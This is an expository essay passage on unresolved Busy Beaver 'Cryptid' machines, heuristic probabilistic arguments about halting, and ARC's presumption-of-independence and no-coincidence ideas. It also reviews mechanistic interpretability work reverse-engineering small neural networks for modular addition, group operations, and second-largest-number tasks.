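Shawn Ligocki suggested the name "Cryptids" for machines like these in *BB(3, 3) is Hard* (2023), after discussing a machine with three states and three symbols. The name compares them to legendary creatures because there are rumours about whether they halt but no proofs.

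BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists nine six-state Cryptids that probviously never halt, including Antihydra, and ten that probviously halt, one of which represents a family of 16. In a probabilistic model, a machine is certain to halt if, for example, its chance of halting is the same every time a rule is applied. If that chance is one in three, as it would be for the champion if its remainders were random, the chance of surviving n applications is (2/3)^n, which shrinks towards zero. For Antihydra, the chance of halting falls so quickly that the total over all future steps remains tiny.

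Blanchard and colleagues mention a machine with three states and three symbols that, by this kind of reasoning, has a 100% chance of halting. If it does halt, it will easily beat its class's record of over 10^17 steps. A long enough simulation could confirm that it halts, whereas no simulation could confirm that Antihydra runs forever. But the run may be much too long for any computer, even one that uses the machine's rules to skip ahead.

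Contributors estimate that one six-state Cryptid has a 3/5 chance of entering a travelling loop and a 2/5 chance of halting, so even someone who fully trusts the probabilistic model can't confidently predict which will happen.

People can sometimes test the randomness assumption on the part of a run that they can compute. For a Cryptid called Space Needle, they look for a power of 2 in a certain sequence. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin, reports that a contributor named Seiji extended the sequence to 100 million terms in September and found none. No term was divisible by 2 more than 25 times, close to the maximum of about 27 expected among 100 million random whole numbers. The last term has over 94 million binary digits, so it could be a power of 2 only if it were divisible by 2 over 94 million times. The sequence looks random in this respect so far, but the test doesn't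 show whether later terms will.

Whether a machine counts as a Cryptid depends partly on how hard people think its problem is. Contributors jokingly present some of these problems as questions in a "Beaver Math Olympiad". The first starts with a = 1 and b = 2. If a is at least b, the pair becomes (a − b, 4b + 2), and otherwise it becomes (2a + 1, b − a). This gives (1, 2), (3, 1), (2, 6), (5, 4), (1, 18) and so on, and the question is whether a and b are ever equal. Blanchard and colleagues count the corresponding machine as a Cryptid, but BusyBeaverWiki lists it only as a potential one because it has no apparent connection to a known open problem.

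*At the Limits of Computability* defines a Cryptid more broadly, as any machine that has an exact, compact description and whose halting is unresolved. It adds eleven six-state machines under this definition, each with Collatz-like rules that the AI system proved correct in Lean. These additions are provisional because contributors might decide that some of the underlying problems are not very hard.

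Contributors have solved some problems of this kind. According to BusyBeaverWiki, one of them used an AI system to write a Lean version of the third Olympiad problem and its solution, and shared it in April 2026. The ninth problem was solved in September. Solving another six-state machine at first required the Baker–Wüstholz theorem, a deep result about how close certain combinations of logarithms can come to zero, but contributors later found a formal proof that avoids it. The right piece of mathematics may solve a short set of rules that has no obvious solution, so the existence of Cryptids doesn't show that their questions are unanswerable.

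### When a probabilistic model is wrong

Blanchard and colleagues warn that all these arguments are open to dispute. They note that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine will halt with probability 1 even when it provably never halts, and they cite a six-state machine as an example.

We can see how this might happen from Skelet #10, the five-state machine with two Fibonacci counters. A mismatch between the counters would make the machine halt, but they always match. Someone who noticed only that the final digits at both ends kept changing might model them as unrelated coin flips and wrongly expect a mismatch soon.

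Antihydra could have a hidden relation of this sort between its odd and even numbers. The simulation is evidence against a strong relation that shows up early, since the counter has grown much as the random walk predicts. A relation that takes effect later is harder to rule out, although nobody has suggested a mechanism for one.

### The presumption of independence

The coin-flip argument treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Researchers at ARC have tried to turn this habit into a general theory. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call it the presumption of independence and note that Terence Tao had already stated it in much the same form. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman applies it to random variables, saying we should presume that two of them are independent until someone argues otherwise.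 For example, we would estimate the average of XY as the average of X times the average of Y, and revise this if we learned that X and Y tend to be large together.

Mathematicians often use such arguments. Neyman cites one that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam gave for Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no nth power of a positive whole number is the sum of two others when n is at least 3. A rough version, which ignores constant factors, starts with the roughly N² pairs of numbers up to N. The nth powers of each pair sum to around N^n, and about one in every N^(n−1) numbers of that size is an nth power. If the sums behave like random numbers of that size, we expect about N^(3−n) solutions at that scale. For n = 4 this is 1/N, which adds up to very little as N repeatedly doubles.

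The same estimate fails for n = 3, where there are no solutions. It predicts a roughly constant number of new solutions each time N doubles, and so infinitely many in total. On this model, a Turing machine searching for a solution would be certain to halt. The proof that there are none shows how to turn any solution in cubes into a smaller one, which is impossible because positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. This proof is an argument to the contrary in Neyman's sense, and anyone who learns of it should lower the estimate to zero.

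Christiano and colleagues want a "heuristic estimator" that would handle such revisions systematically. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return an estimate that further arguments could change. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the next argument can be expected to raise the estimate, the estimate should already be higher.

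This probability estimate for Antihydra comes from reasoning about the machine's rules, with the simulation supplying a starting value for the counter. It can't come from sampling, because Antihydra has only one run. ARC similarly aims to base its mechanistic estimates for networks on the structure of the weights.

### The no-coincidence principle

The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that when an "apparently outrageous coincidence" occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, we would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof. Eric Neyman proposes a formal version of this principle in Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025).

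The proposal concerns reversible circuits, which turn each string of bits into a string of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit on 3n bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. A circuit that behaved randomly would be extremely unlikely to have P. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that does too, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly e^(−1,024), or 1 in 10^445, and for general n it is roughly e^(−2^n).

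Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. If a circuit simply flips every bit, an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. Neyman conjectures that there is always some reason of this kind, and that it can take the form of a short string. More exactly, the conjecture is that a polynomial-time algorithm V exists, which takes a circuit and an advice string, and for which both of these statements are true:

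1. For every circuit C with property P, there is an advice string, of length polynomial in the size of C, that makes V accept.
2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

The advice only has to point to structure that makes it unsurprising for the circuit to have property P. It need not prove that the circuit has P, so V may sometimes accept a circuit that lacks it. If we replaced 99% with 100%, the advice would have to be a proof, and the conjecture would become equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that, with a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

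ARC's interest comes from neural networks. A trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, and Neyman wants to find the structure that accounts for this. The explanations need not make sense to people, as long as an algorithm can use them. Neyman adds that if the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction. ARC has since taken up a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as outperforming random sampling at understanding a network's outputs.

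### Whether Cryptids are coincidences

Neyman does not discuss Turing machines, but we can apply the principle to them. The random-walk argument predicts that Antihydra will never halt, because the counter has an enormous lead. If Antihydra never halts, then, it is not a coincidence, and the principle does not imply that there is any further reason. Antihydra may run forever even if no proof of this exists.

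Halting would be the coincidence. A probability below 10^−28,723,042,565 corresponds to more than 95 billion bits of surprise, while the machine's table takes only 56 bits to specify. If it did halt, anyone who accepts Gowers' principle would expect some hidden structure that makes the odd numbers eventually outnumber the even ones.

Smaller coincidences need no explanation if there were enough chances for them to occur. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, gives the example of possibilities that take 10 bits to specify and each have a 1% chance of occurring. About ten of the 1,024 possibilities should occur, and the principle doesn't require a reason for those ten. The five-state champion's long run needs no explanation either. It had about a 1 in 195 chance, which is under 8 bits of luck, and picking the machine from the list of 181 million allows for about 27 bits. ARC's standard for understanding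 a network similarly allows for the selection that training has done.

Cryptids count against a stronger hope, that every lasting pattern in a short program has a short proof, though not conclusively, since a proof for Antihydra might still be found. But Neyman expects something similar with circuits, and thinks that the no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC (ZF with the axiom of choice). We may never rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance, however implausible that is.

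The short descriptions of Cryptids' behaviour are less encouraging than they may look, because these machines are selected for having them. Brubaker observes that the most notable five- and six-state machines studied so far all have fairly simple high-level rules, although some researchers had expected the longest-running ones to be "spaghetti code". But people call a machine a Cryptid only after finding its rules, and they can show that a six-state champion halts only if they find rules that let them skip most of its run. A machine with no short description would probably remain an ordinary holdout. BusyBeaverWiki notes a few chaotic machines with no apparent connection to any known problem.

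We have a complete account of how Antihydra works, but no proof about its infinitely many future steps. The situation is almost the reverse for a trained network. Anyone can measure the accuracy of ARC's 432-parameter network, but nobody has a complete account of how its weights produce that accuracy.

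## Reverse-engineered networks for modular arithmetic, groups and finite automata

Researchers have claimed complete explanations of some networks much larger than the one ARC has been unable to explain. The best-known of these adds whole numbers modulo 113, which means it gives the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Its layer sizes imply about 226,000 weights, more than 500 times as many as ARC's network has. If the claimed explanation is right, the number of weights is not what makes ARC's network hard to explain.

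### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task, using 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Its attention layer combines information from different positions in the input, and a layer of 512 ReLU neurons then processes the result. The network soon got the training pairs right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

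According to Nanda and colleagues, the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Let w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, called a frequency. The network first turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on the circle. The attention and ReLU layers then compute

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

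Finally, the output weights give each possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The right answer scores 1 and all others score lower, but on a single circle some wrong answers score very close to 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles. The table shows how an answer that is wrong by 8 scores if we weight the circles equally, as the network roughly does.

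| Frequency k | Right answer | Answer wrong by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

A weighted sum of the five scores accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove or replace part of a network to see how the loss changes. The loss rose significantly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the outputs, and fell by 70% when they removed everything except the five. They also found that 433 of the 512 neurons closely follow a formula in sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing those neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

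This is good evidence that the five circles perform nearly all the useful computation. It also means the explanation describes a slightly better program than the one in the weights, which still contain some noise.

The explanation also helped make sense of grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the five frequencies during training and found that the network memorises answers for about 1,400 passes, then gradually builds the circles over the next 8,000 while its accuracy on unseen pairs stays low. That accuracy jumps only when the network loses the memorised answers, which happens because training penalises large weights.

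### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*, because it works like adding hours on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They found it in a transformer trained to add modulo 59. But when they fixed the attention layer to weight every position equally, training produced a different method, which they called the Pizza algorithm.

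The Pizza algorithm also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them:

½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their halfway points on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to find which line the point is nearest to, or which slice of the pizza it is in. This takes absolute values instead of products, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. ReLU neurons compute absolute values easily, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

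The score for an answer c is now about |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on a − b. This factor is close to zero when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoints don't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three. The Clock network needed only three circles to get everything right.

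The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the Pizza network, the Pizza formula accounted for over 99% of the variance in its outputs, while the Clock formula accounted for about 75%. Someone who knew only the Clock algorithm might have considered 75% a partial success and attributed the remaining variance to noise.

As Zhong and colleagues gradually restored attention, networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and some may have used both. Many others used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in circles. The test for a circle was strict, so some of the others may have narrowly missed it. But some arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

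### Looking for one algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are two versions of the same algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us work out a number's remainder after division by a large number from its remainders after division by smaller ones. For example, a number that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must leave remainder 10 when divided by 91.

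This doesn't work directly for 59 or 113, which are prime. But a neuron that follows a wave of one frequency narrows down the possibilities in a similar way, because it is active only for answers that are close together on that circle. Together, a few frequencies give one answer a clearly higher score than the rest. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, six random frequencies are enough for addition modulo 113 to have at least a 90% chance that the right answer beats all others by a tenth of its own score. For a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough.

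They tested this on networks with one to four layers, both transformers and plain feedforward networks, and could often replace every neuron with a fitted wave, or a sum of waves, without reducing accuracy. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) similarly proposes that these networks all approximate the same geometric map and differ only in the intermediate steps. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) also finds sparse sets of frequencies in RNNs trained on modular addition.

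Whether this makes Clock and Pizza the same algorithm depends on how much detail we want. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their data differently. The comparison seems fair, but we couldn't use a description general enough to cover both algorithms to predict that the Pizza network will do poorly on opposite numbers.

The original explanation relies on trigonometric identities that require products, but ReLU neurons only add and clip. McCracken and colleagues point out that nobody had explained how the neurons produce these products, and offer their own account as a step towards an explanation. A network with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding (the table that turns each input into a list of numbers) uses every possible frequency. Adding either a layer or an embedding reduces this to a handful. McCracken and colleagues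 don't know why this happens or how many neurons each frequency needs.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) examines how training finds these frequencies in two-layer networks. It describes a kind of lottery in which frequencies compete and the random starting weights give some an advantage. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), networks trained on many other modular operations are difficult to analyse exactly because there is no known algorithm to compare them with.

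### Competing explanations of networks that combine shuffles

Modular addition combines the elements of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards form another group, called S5. The task for S5 is to predict the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing two given shuffles in order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with 128 hidden neurons to combine two elements of a group, a and b, and explained the networks with a generalisation of the Clock algorithm. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and then, for each possible answer c, multiplies the result by the matrix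 that undoes c. The score for c is the sum of the diagonal entries, which is highest when c is the right answer.

In Chughtai and colleagues' main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the outputs. Removing the matrix products for the more important one raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. They concluded that they could characterise all the circuits that networks learn for this task, although networks that differed only in their random starting weights often used different representations.

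In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same type of network on the same task but reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts shuffles into cosets, sets such as "all shuffles that move the fifth card to the top".

One such neuron helps test whether two shuffles, done in turn, move the fifth card to the top. If the first shuffle moves the fifth card to place j, and the second moves the card in place k to the top, the fifth card ends up on top only if j = k. As j goes from 1 to 5, the neuron receives −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the first shuffle. As k goes from 1 to 5, it receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from the second. These add up to 0 exactly when j = k. ReLU also turns negative totals into 0, so the network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed. If either neuron is active, the fifth card does not end up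 on top. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, are enough to identify any of the 120 shuffles.

Stander and colleagues tested this account on 128 networks. Reversing the signs for one of the two shuffles reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%, as they predicted. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lets one neuron compute what takes two ReLU neurons, which cut the loss from about 2 × 10^−6 to 4 × 10^−13. They found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the simplest representation, where each matrix is just 1 or −1.

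Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier groups had overlooked. The representation that S5 networks use most is four-dimensional and contains five evenly spaced vectors that every shuffle's matrix rearranges. The neurons are built from these vectors, so each neuron belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Both groups were right about individual neurons but had not worked out how the neurons combine.

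This also explained why networks tend to learn that representation rather than another with matrices of the same size. The first needs 5² = 25 neurons, while the other needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 10² = 100 neurons.

Even so, Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the 100 networks they trained. They found this out by trying to turn their explanation into proofs of accuracy, which failed for the other half. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset explanation cannot fit, and the results again seemed to support it. So an intervention can refute an explanation, but passing one is weaker evidence than it appears. The same caution applies to the ablations in the modular addition work, although those tested much more specific formulas.

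Theorists have since made some progress on how such networks learn. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses two-layer networks trained on every pair of group elements. But nobody can yet predict which representations a particular network will use, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists finding the probability of each representation as an open problem for mathematicians.

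### Turning recurrent networks into programs

Automatically extracting programs from networks would let researchers explain many more of them. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces MIPS, a system that does this for some RNNs. MIPS searches for the smallest RNN that can learn a task perfectly, then tries to convert that network into a short Python program.

The method first rewrites the weights in a simpler but equivalent form and rounds any that are within 0.01 of a whole number. Next it runs the network on many inputs and looks for a pattern in the hidden states. If these form a few tight clusters, it labels each cluster with bits. If they form a regular grid, it labels them with whole numbers. For example, the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7 all have the form 1.5n + 0.2, with n equal to 1, 2, 4 and 5. Finally, it searches for short formulas that give the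 next label and the output.

One task was to add two binary numbers digit by digit. The network's hidden states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the current output digit and the digit to carry. The network added by carrying, as children learn to do in school, and MIPS recovered this method without a description of it in advance.

MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks, or 52%. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote programs directly from examples, solved 30, though this comparison is now mainly of historical interest. MIPS alone solved 13. It failed on almost half the tasks even though Michaud and colleagues had chosen tasks that an RNN should be able to do, dropped those that their RNNs failed to learn perfectly, and made the networks as small as they could. Like a decider's UNKNOWN, a failure is inconclusive, and the network may still have a simple program. The successes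 are less certain than a decider's answers, because MIPS tests its programs on examples and doesn't prove them correct.

### A finite automaton that forms during training

van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, looked at how an RNN comes to contain a program in the first place. Their network read a sequence of 0s and 1s and had to output 1 if the number of 1s so far was odd and 0 if it was even. A finite automaton needs only two states for this. It changes state whenever it reads a 1 and stays where it is when it reads a 0.

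The RNN had 100 hidden neurons and was trained on all sequences of up to ten symbols. To extract an automaton from it, van Rossem and Saxe treated each distinct hidden state as a state of the automaton and recorded which state each symbol led to. Two sequences that leave the network in the same hidden state lead to the same automaton state, because the network will respond identically to whatever comes next.

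At first, the extracted automaton grew into a tree, with separate states for different sequences. The tree could fit the training data but didn't help with longer sequences. Just as the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and eventually only finitely many remained. From then on, the network was right on sequences of every length tested, up to 10,000.

The loss does not directly reward a network for handling longer sequences. The states merge because the output depends continuously on the hidden state. If two sequences should lead to the same outputs and the network already gets one of them right, moving the other's hidden state closer to the first's is a fast way to reduce the loss. In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden states merged, and both states in every pair required the same output after every possible continuation. According to the theory, merging also needs enough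 training data and small starting weights. States for short sequences may stay separate, so the final automaton can have more than two states, but it still gives the right answers.

This result resembles the closed set arguments for Turing machines, though van Rossem and Saxe don't draw the comparison. Once every symbol leads from each state on the list to a state on the list, a finite check covers sequences of any length. But a network's hidden state is a vector of decimal numbers, and two states that have "merged" may still differ slightly. A proof would also have to show that these differences never grow large enough to matter.

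### Thousands of explanations for a tiny network

The dispute over S5 raised the possibility that more than one explanation of a network could pass the usual tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues investigated this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and 18 connection weights.

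They first ran every possible circuit in this network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose one outputs 0 when both inputs are false, 1 when one of them is true, and 2 when both are. The neuron is an OR gate if we count 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only 2 as "true". It is more natural to say that the neuron counts its true inputs, but Méloux and colleagues allowed only logic gates. Some of the 45,543 interpretations may therefore be partial descriptions of the same mechanism.

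They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", or as "a without b, or b without a". To test a match, they replaced the neurons' values with the values they took on another input and checked that the network's output changed as the algorithm's output would. They tried two algorithms by hand. Both matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to its neurons.

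As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer interpretations, at least up to four gates, which suggests that more demanding tasks allow fewer interpretations.

XOR is also an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so there are few outputs on which an explanation could be wrong. The formula for modular addition has to match scores for 113 answers on each of 12,769 inputs, and it would be surprising if thousands of unrelated formulas did so equally well. But having more inputs doesn't always rule out competing explanations. The S5 networks have 14,400 possible inputs, and two different explanations each passed the tests in the paper that proposed it.

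### Whether there has to be one explanation

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control the network. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. The Turing machine work supports this view when the goal is to determine whether a machine has some property. Xu and mxdys gave different arguments that Skelet #17 never halts, and we don't need to decide which one gives the real reason to know that it doesn't halt.

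Uniqueness matters more when the goal is to describe the mechanism. People derived the rules for the five-state champion and Antihydra from the machines' tables, so two correct sets of rules for the same machine can't contradict each other. A circuit explanation is less closely tied to the weights, because researchers leave out part of the network, label the rest, and then test the result. Méloux and colleagues consider requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any component. They found that preferring simpler explanations isn't enough to single out one.

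Another reply is that different circuits may be parts or versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) takes this position and cites evidence that the language model Llama-2 7B has several parallel pathways that write the same answer. In that case, researchers who find different circuits could all be right. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to search for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so at least some of the disagreement comes from the analysis.

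The most recent evidence comes from *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which took groups of neurons that an analyst might report as the explanation for a language model's answer and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

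## Recurrent networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

We can avoid arguing over which explanation of a network is right by judging each explanation by what it lets us calculate. ARC does this in AlgZoo, a collection of small networks it released in January 2026. If training has optimised a network to do a task well, ARC counts a mechanistic estimate of how well the network does the task as an explanation.

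AlgZoo contains RNNs and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, in four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the RNNs that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence, and describes three of them in detail:

| Hidden neurons | Numbers in the sequence | Parameters | Accuracy | ARC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Fully understood |
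| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less fully understood |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | Not fully understood |

### Estimating without generalising from samples

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Michael Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives the working rule of never assuming that behaviour we haven't examined resembles behaviour we have examined.

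Winer illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Someone using random sampling would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. For a mechanistic estimate, we divide by 2^30 instead and get about 0.00000004. Here we presume that the scores average zero and are unrelated to one another, so we can't use the 1,000 known scores to predict the other billion. We may still choose the 1,000 numbers at random, as long as we don't generalise from them.

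The first of ARC's two tests compares an estimate's squared error with that of random sampling, and it is hard to pass. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 2,900 multiplications. Measuring the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points takes 10,000 runs, or about 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second. A mechanistic method has to be at least as accurate with the same number of multiplications.

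A single estimate could be close by luck. ARC therefore adds enough noise to the weights to change the network's accuracy significantly, and averages the method's squared error over many noisy versions. Training new networks from different random starting points is a better check but takes more compute.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that some mechanistic method can always pass this test, and calls this the matching sampling principle. In the more formal version, every architecture has an estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation that the estimator takes as input. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the list of weights. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must take no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network, and its squared error must be at most ε² times the variance of the output. Averaging 1/ε² random samples gives exactly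 this expected error.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could include the answer, such as "95.3%". The full statement closes it by splitting the input into two parts. Someone picks the first part at random after the explanation is fixed, and the estimator has to give the average output over all possible second parts. For a network that reads ten numbers, the first part might be the first five. The estimator would then have to estimate how often the network is right on sequences that begin with those five numbers, and no short explanation could list the answers for every possible beginning.

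The second test is surprise accounting, which counts an outcome with a probability of 1 in 2^k as k bits of surprise. We add the surprise of everything we had to check about the weights to any surprise that remains in the network's accuracy given the estimate. To pass, the total must not exceed the bits of selection from training.

### The ten-parameter network

Call the two inputs x and y. The network should pick the second position when y is smaller than x. Let D be the second output minus the first, so the network picks the second position when D is positive.

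ARC rescales the neurons so that W_hi is exactly (1, −1), without changing what the network does. The rows of the trained W_hh are then (−a, b) and (c, −d), where a and d are between 0 and 1, and b and c are at least 1. The output weights give D = q·h₂ − p·h₁, where h₁ and h₂ are the final values of the two neurons, and p and q are positive.

After the first number, only one neuron is on, and which one depends on the sign of x. Working through the second step gives six regions, each with its own linear formula for D:

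| x | y | Neurons on | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Below ax | Second | q(cx − y) |
| Positive | Between ax and cx | Both | (pa + qc)x − (p + q)y |
| Positive | Above cx | First | −p(y − ax) |
| Negative | Above dx | First | −p(y − bx) |
| Negative | Between bx and dx | Both | (pb + qd)x − (p + q)y |
| Negative | Below bx | Second | q(dx − y) |

In the four regions with one neuron on, D has the right sign whatever the exact weights are. In the first row, for example, y is below ax and therefore below x, and D is positive. The line y = x runs through the other two regions, where D changes sign exactly on that line only if the multipliers of x and y are equal. In the trained network they agree to about one part in 2,048 (2^11).

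This is enough to calculate the error rate. In each of the two regions, the network's dividing line is about 1/4,096 of a radian away from y = x, and the network is wrong for inputs in the wedge between the two lines. Inputs from a normal distribution are equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The two wedges together take up 1/2,048 of a radian out of 2π, so the network should be wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs. ARC finds almost the same rate when it runs the network. The calculation takes a few operations, while random sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

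The surprise accounting goes as follows:

| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether a, b, c and d are above or below 1 | 4 |
| Which multiplier is larger in each of the four regions with one neuron on | 4 |
| Near-equality of the multipliers in the two regions with both neurons on | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

A check that could have gone either way counts as 1 bit, and a match to one part in 2^11 counts as 11 bits. The four comparisons in the third row follow from the four size checks (if c is at least 1, then qc is at least q), so one could argue for a total of 36.

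ARC thinks training plausibly put about 40 bits of selection into this network, since training probably had to make the multipliers nearly equal to get such high accuracy. That estimate is far below the upper limit of 320 bits, which is the size of the ten weights. This is why ARC is fairly comfortable saying that it fully understands the network.

The argument is somewhat like a closed set argument for a Turing machine, though ARC doesn't draw the comparison. Both use a short list of cases to cover infinitely many possibilities, and neither requires us to know everything about any one possibility.

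### Too many regions to check

The same method fails on deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps. The ten-parameter network has two regions after the first number and six after the second. If the count kept tripling, a network that read ten numbers would have 39,366 regions. An explanation that checked one bit in each region would be far longer than the list of 432 weights, which takes up 13,824 bits. It would also take more computation than getting a good estimate by sampling. With 16 neurons, the number of regions could grow much faster than this.

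The 32-parameter network is already too deep for ARC to accept an explanation that goes through every region. Instead, ARC looks for approximate symmetries in the weights, so that one check can cover several regions. The task itself has a symmetry, because the second-largest of three numbers is the middle one, and changing the sign of all three doesn't change which one is in the middle. If a network respects this symmetry, what we learn about one region also holds for the opposite region.

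ARC produced two estimates of the 32-parameter network's accuracy, which rely on different symmetries and use different amounts of computing. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC says "more or less" because it is less sure that the network passes the surprise test.

The analysis also let ARC build a better network of this kind by hand, with an accuracy of 99.99%. This shows that ARC understood how such a network can solve the task, but it is weaker evidence that ARC understood the trained network, whose errors on 1.5% of inputs also need explaining.

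### A running maximum in the 432-parameter network

For the largest of the three networks, ARC looked for useful quantities in the hidden state, as analysts do for Turing machines. After rescaling the neurons, it found five that depend almost entirely on one another and on the current input. Write n2 for the value of neuron 2, and so on, and x for the number that has just arrived. The rules are approximately:

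- new n2 = n2 + n4
- new n4 = ReLU(x − n2 − n4)
- new n7 = ReLU(n2 + n4 − x)
- new n6 = ReLU(n2 − x)
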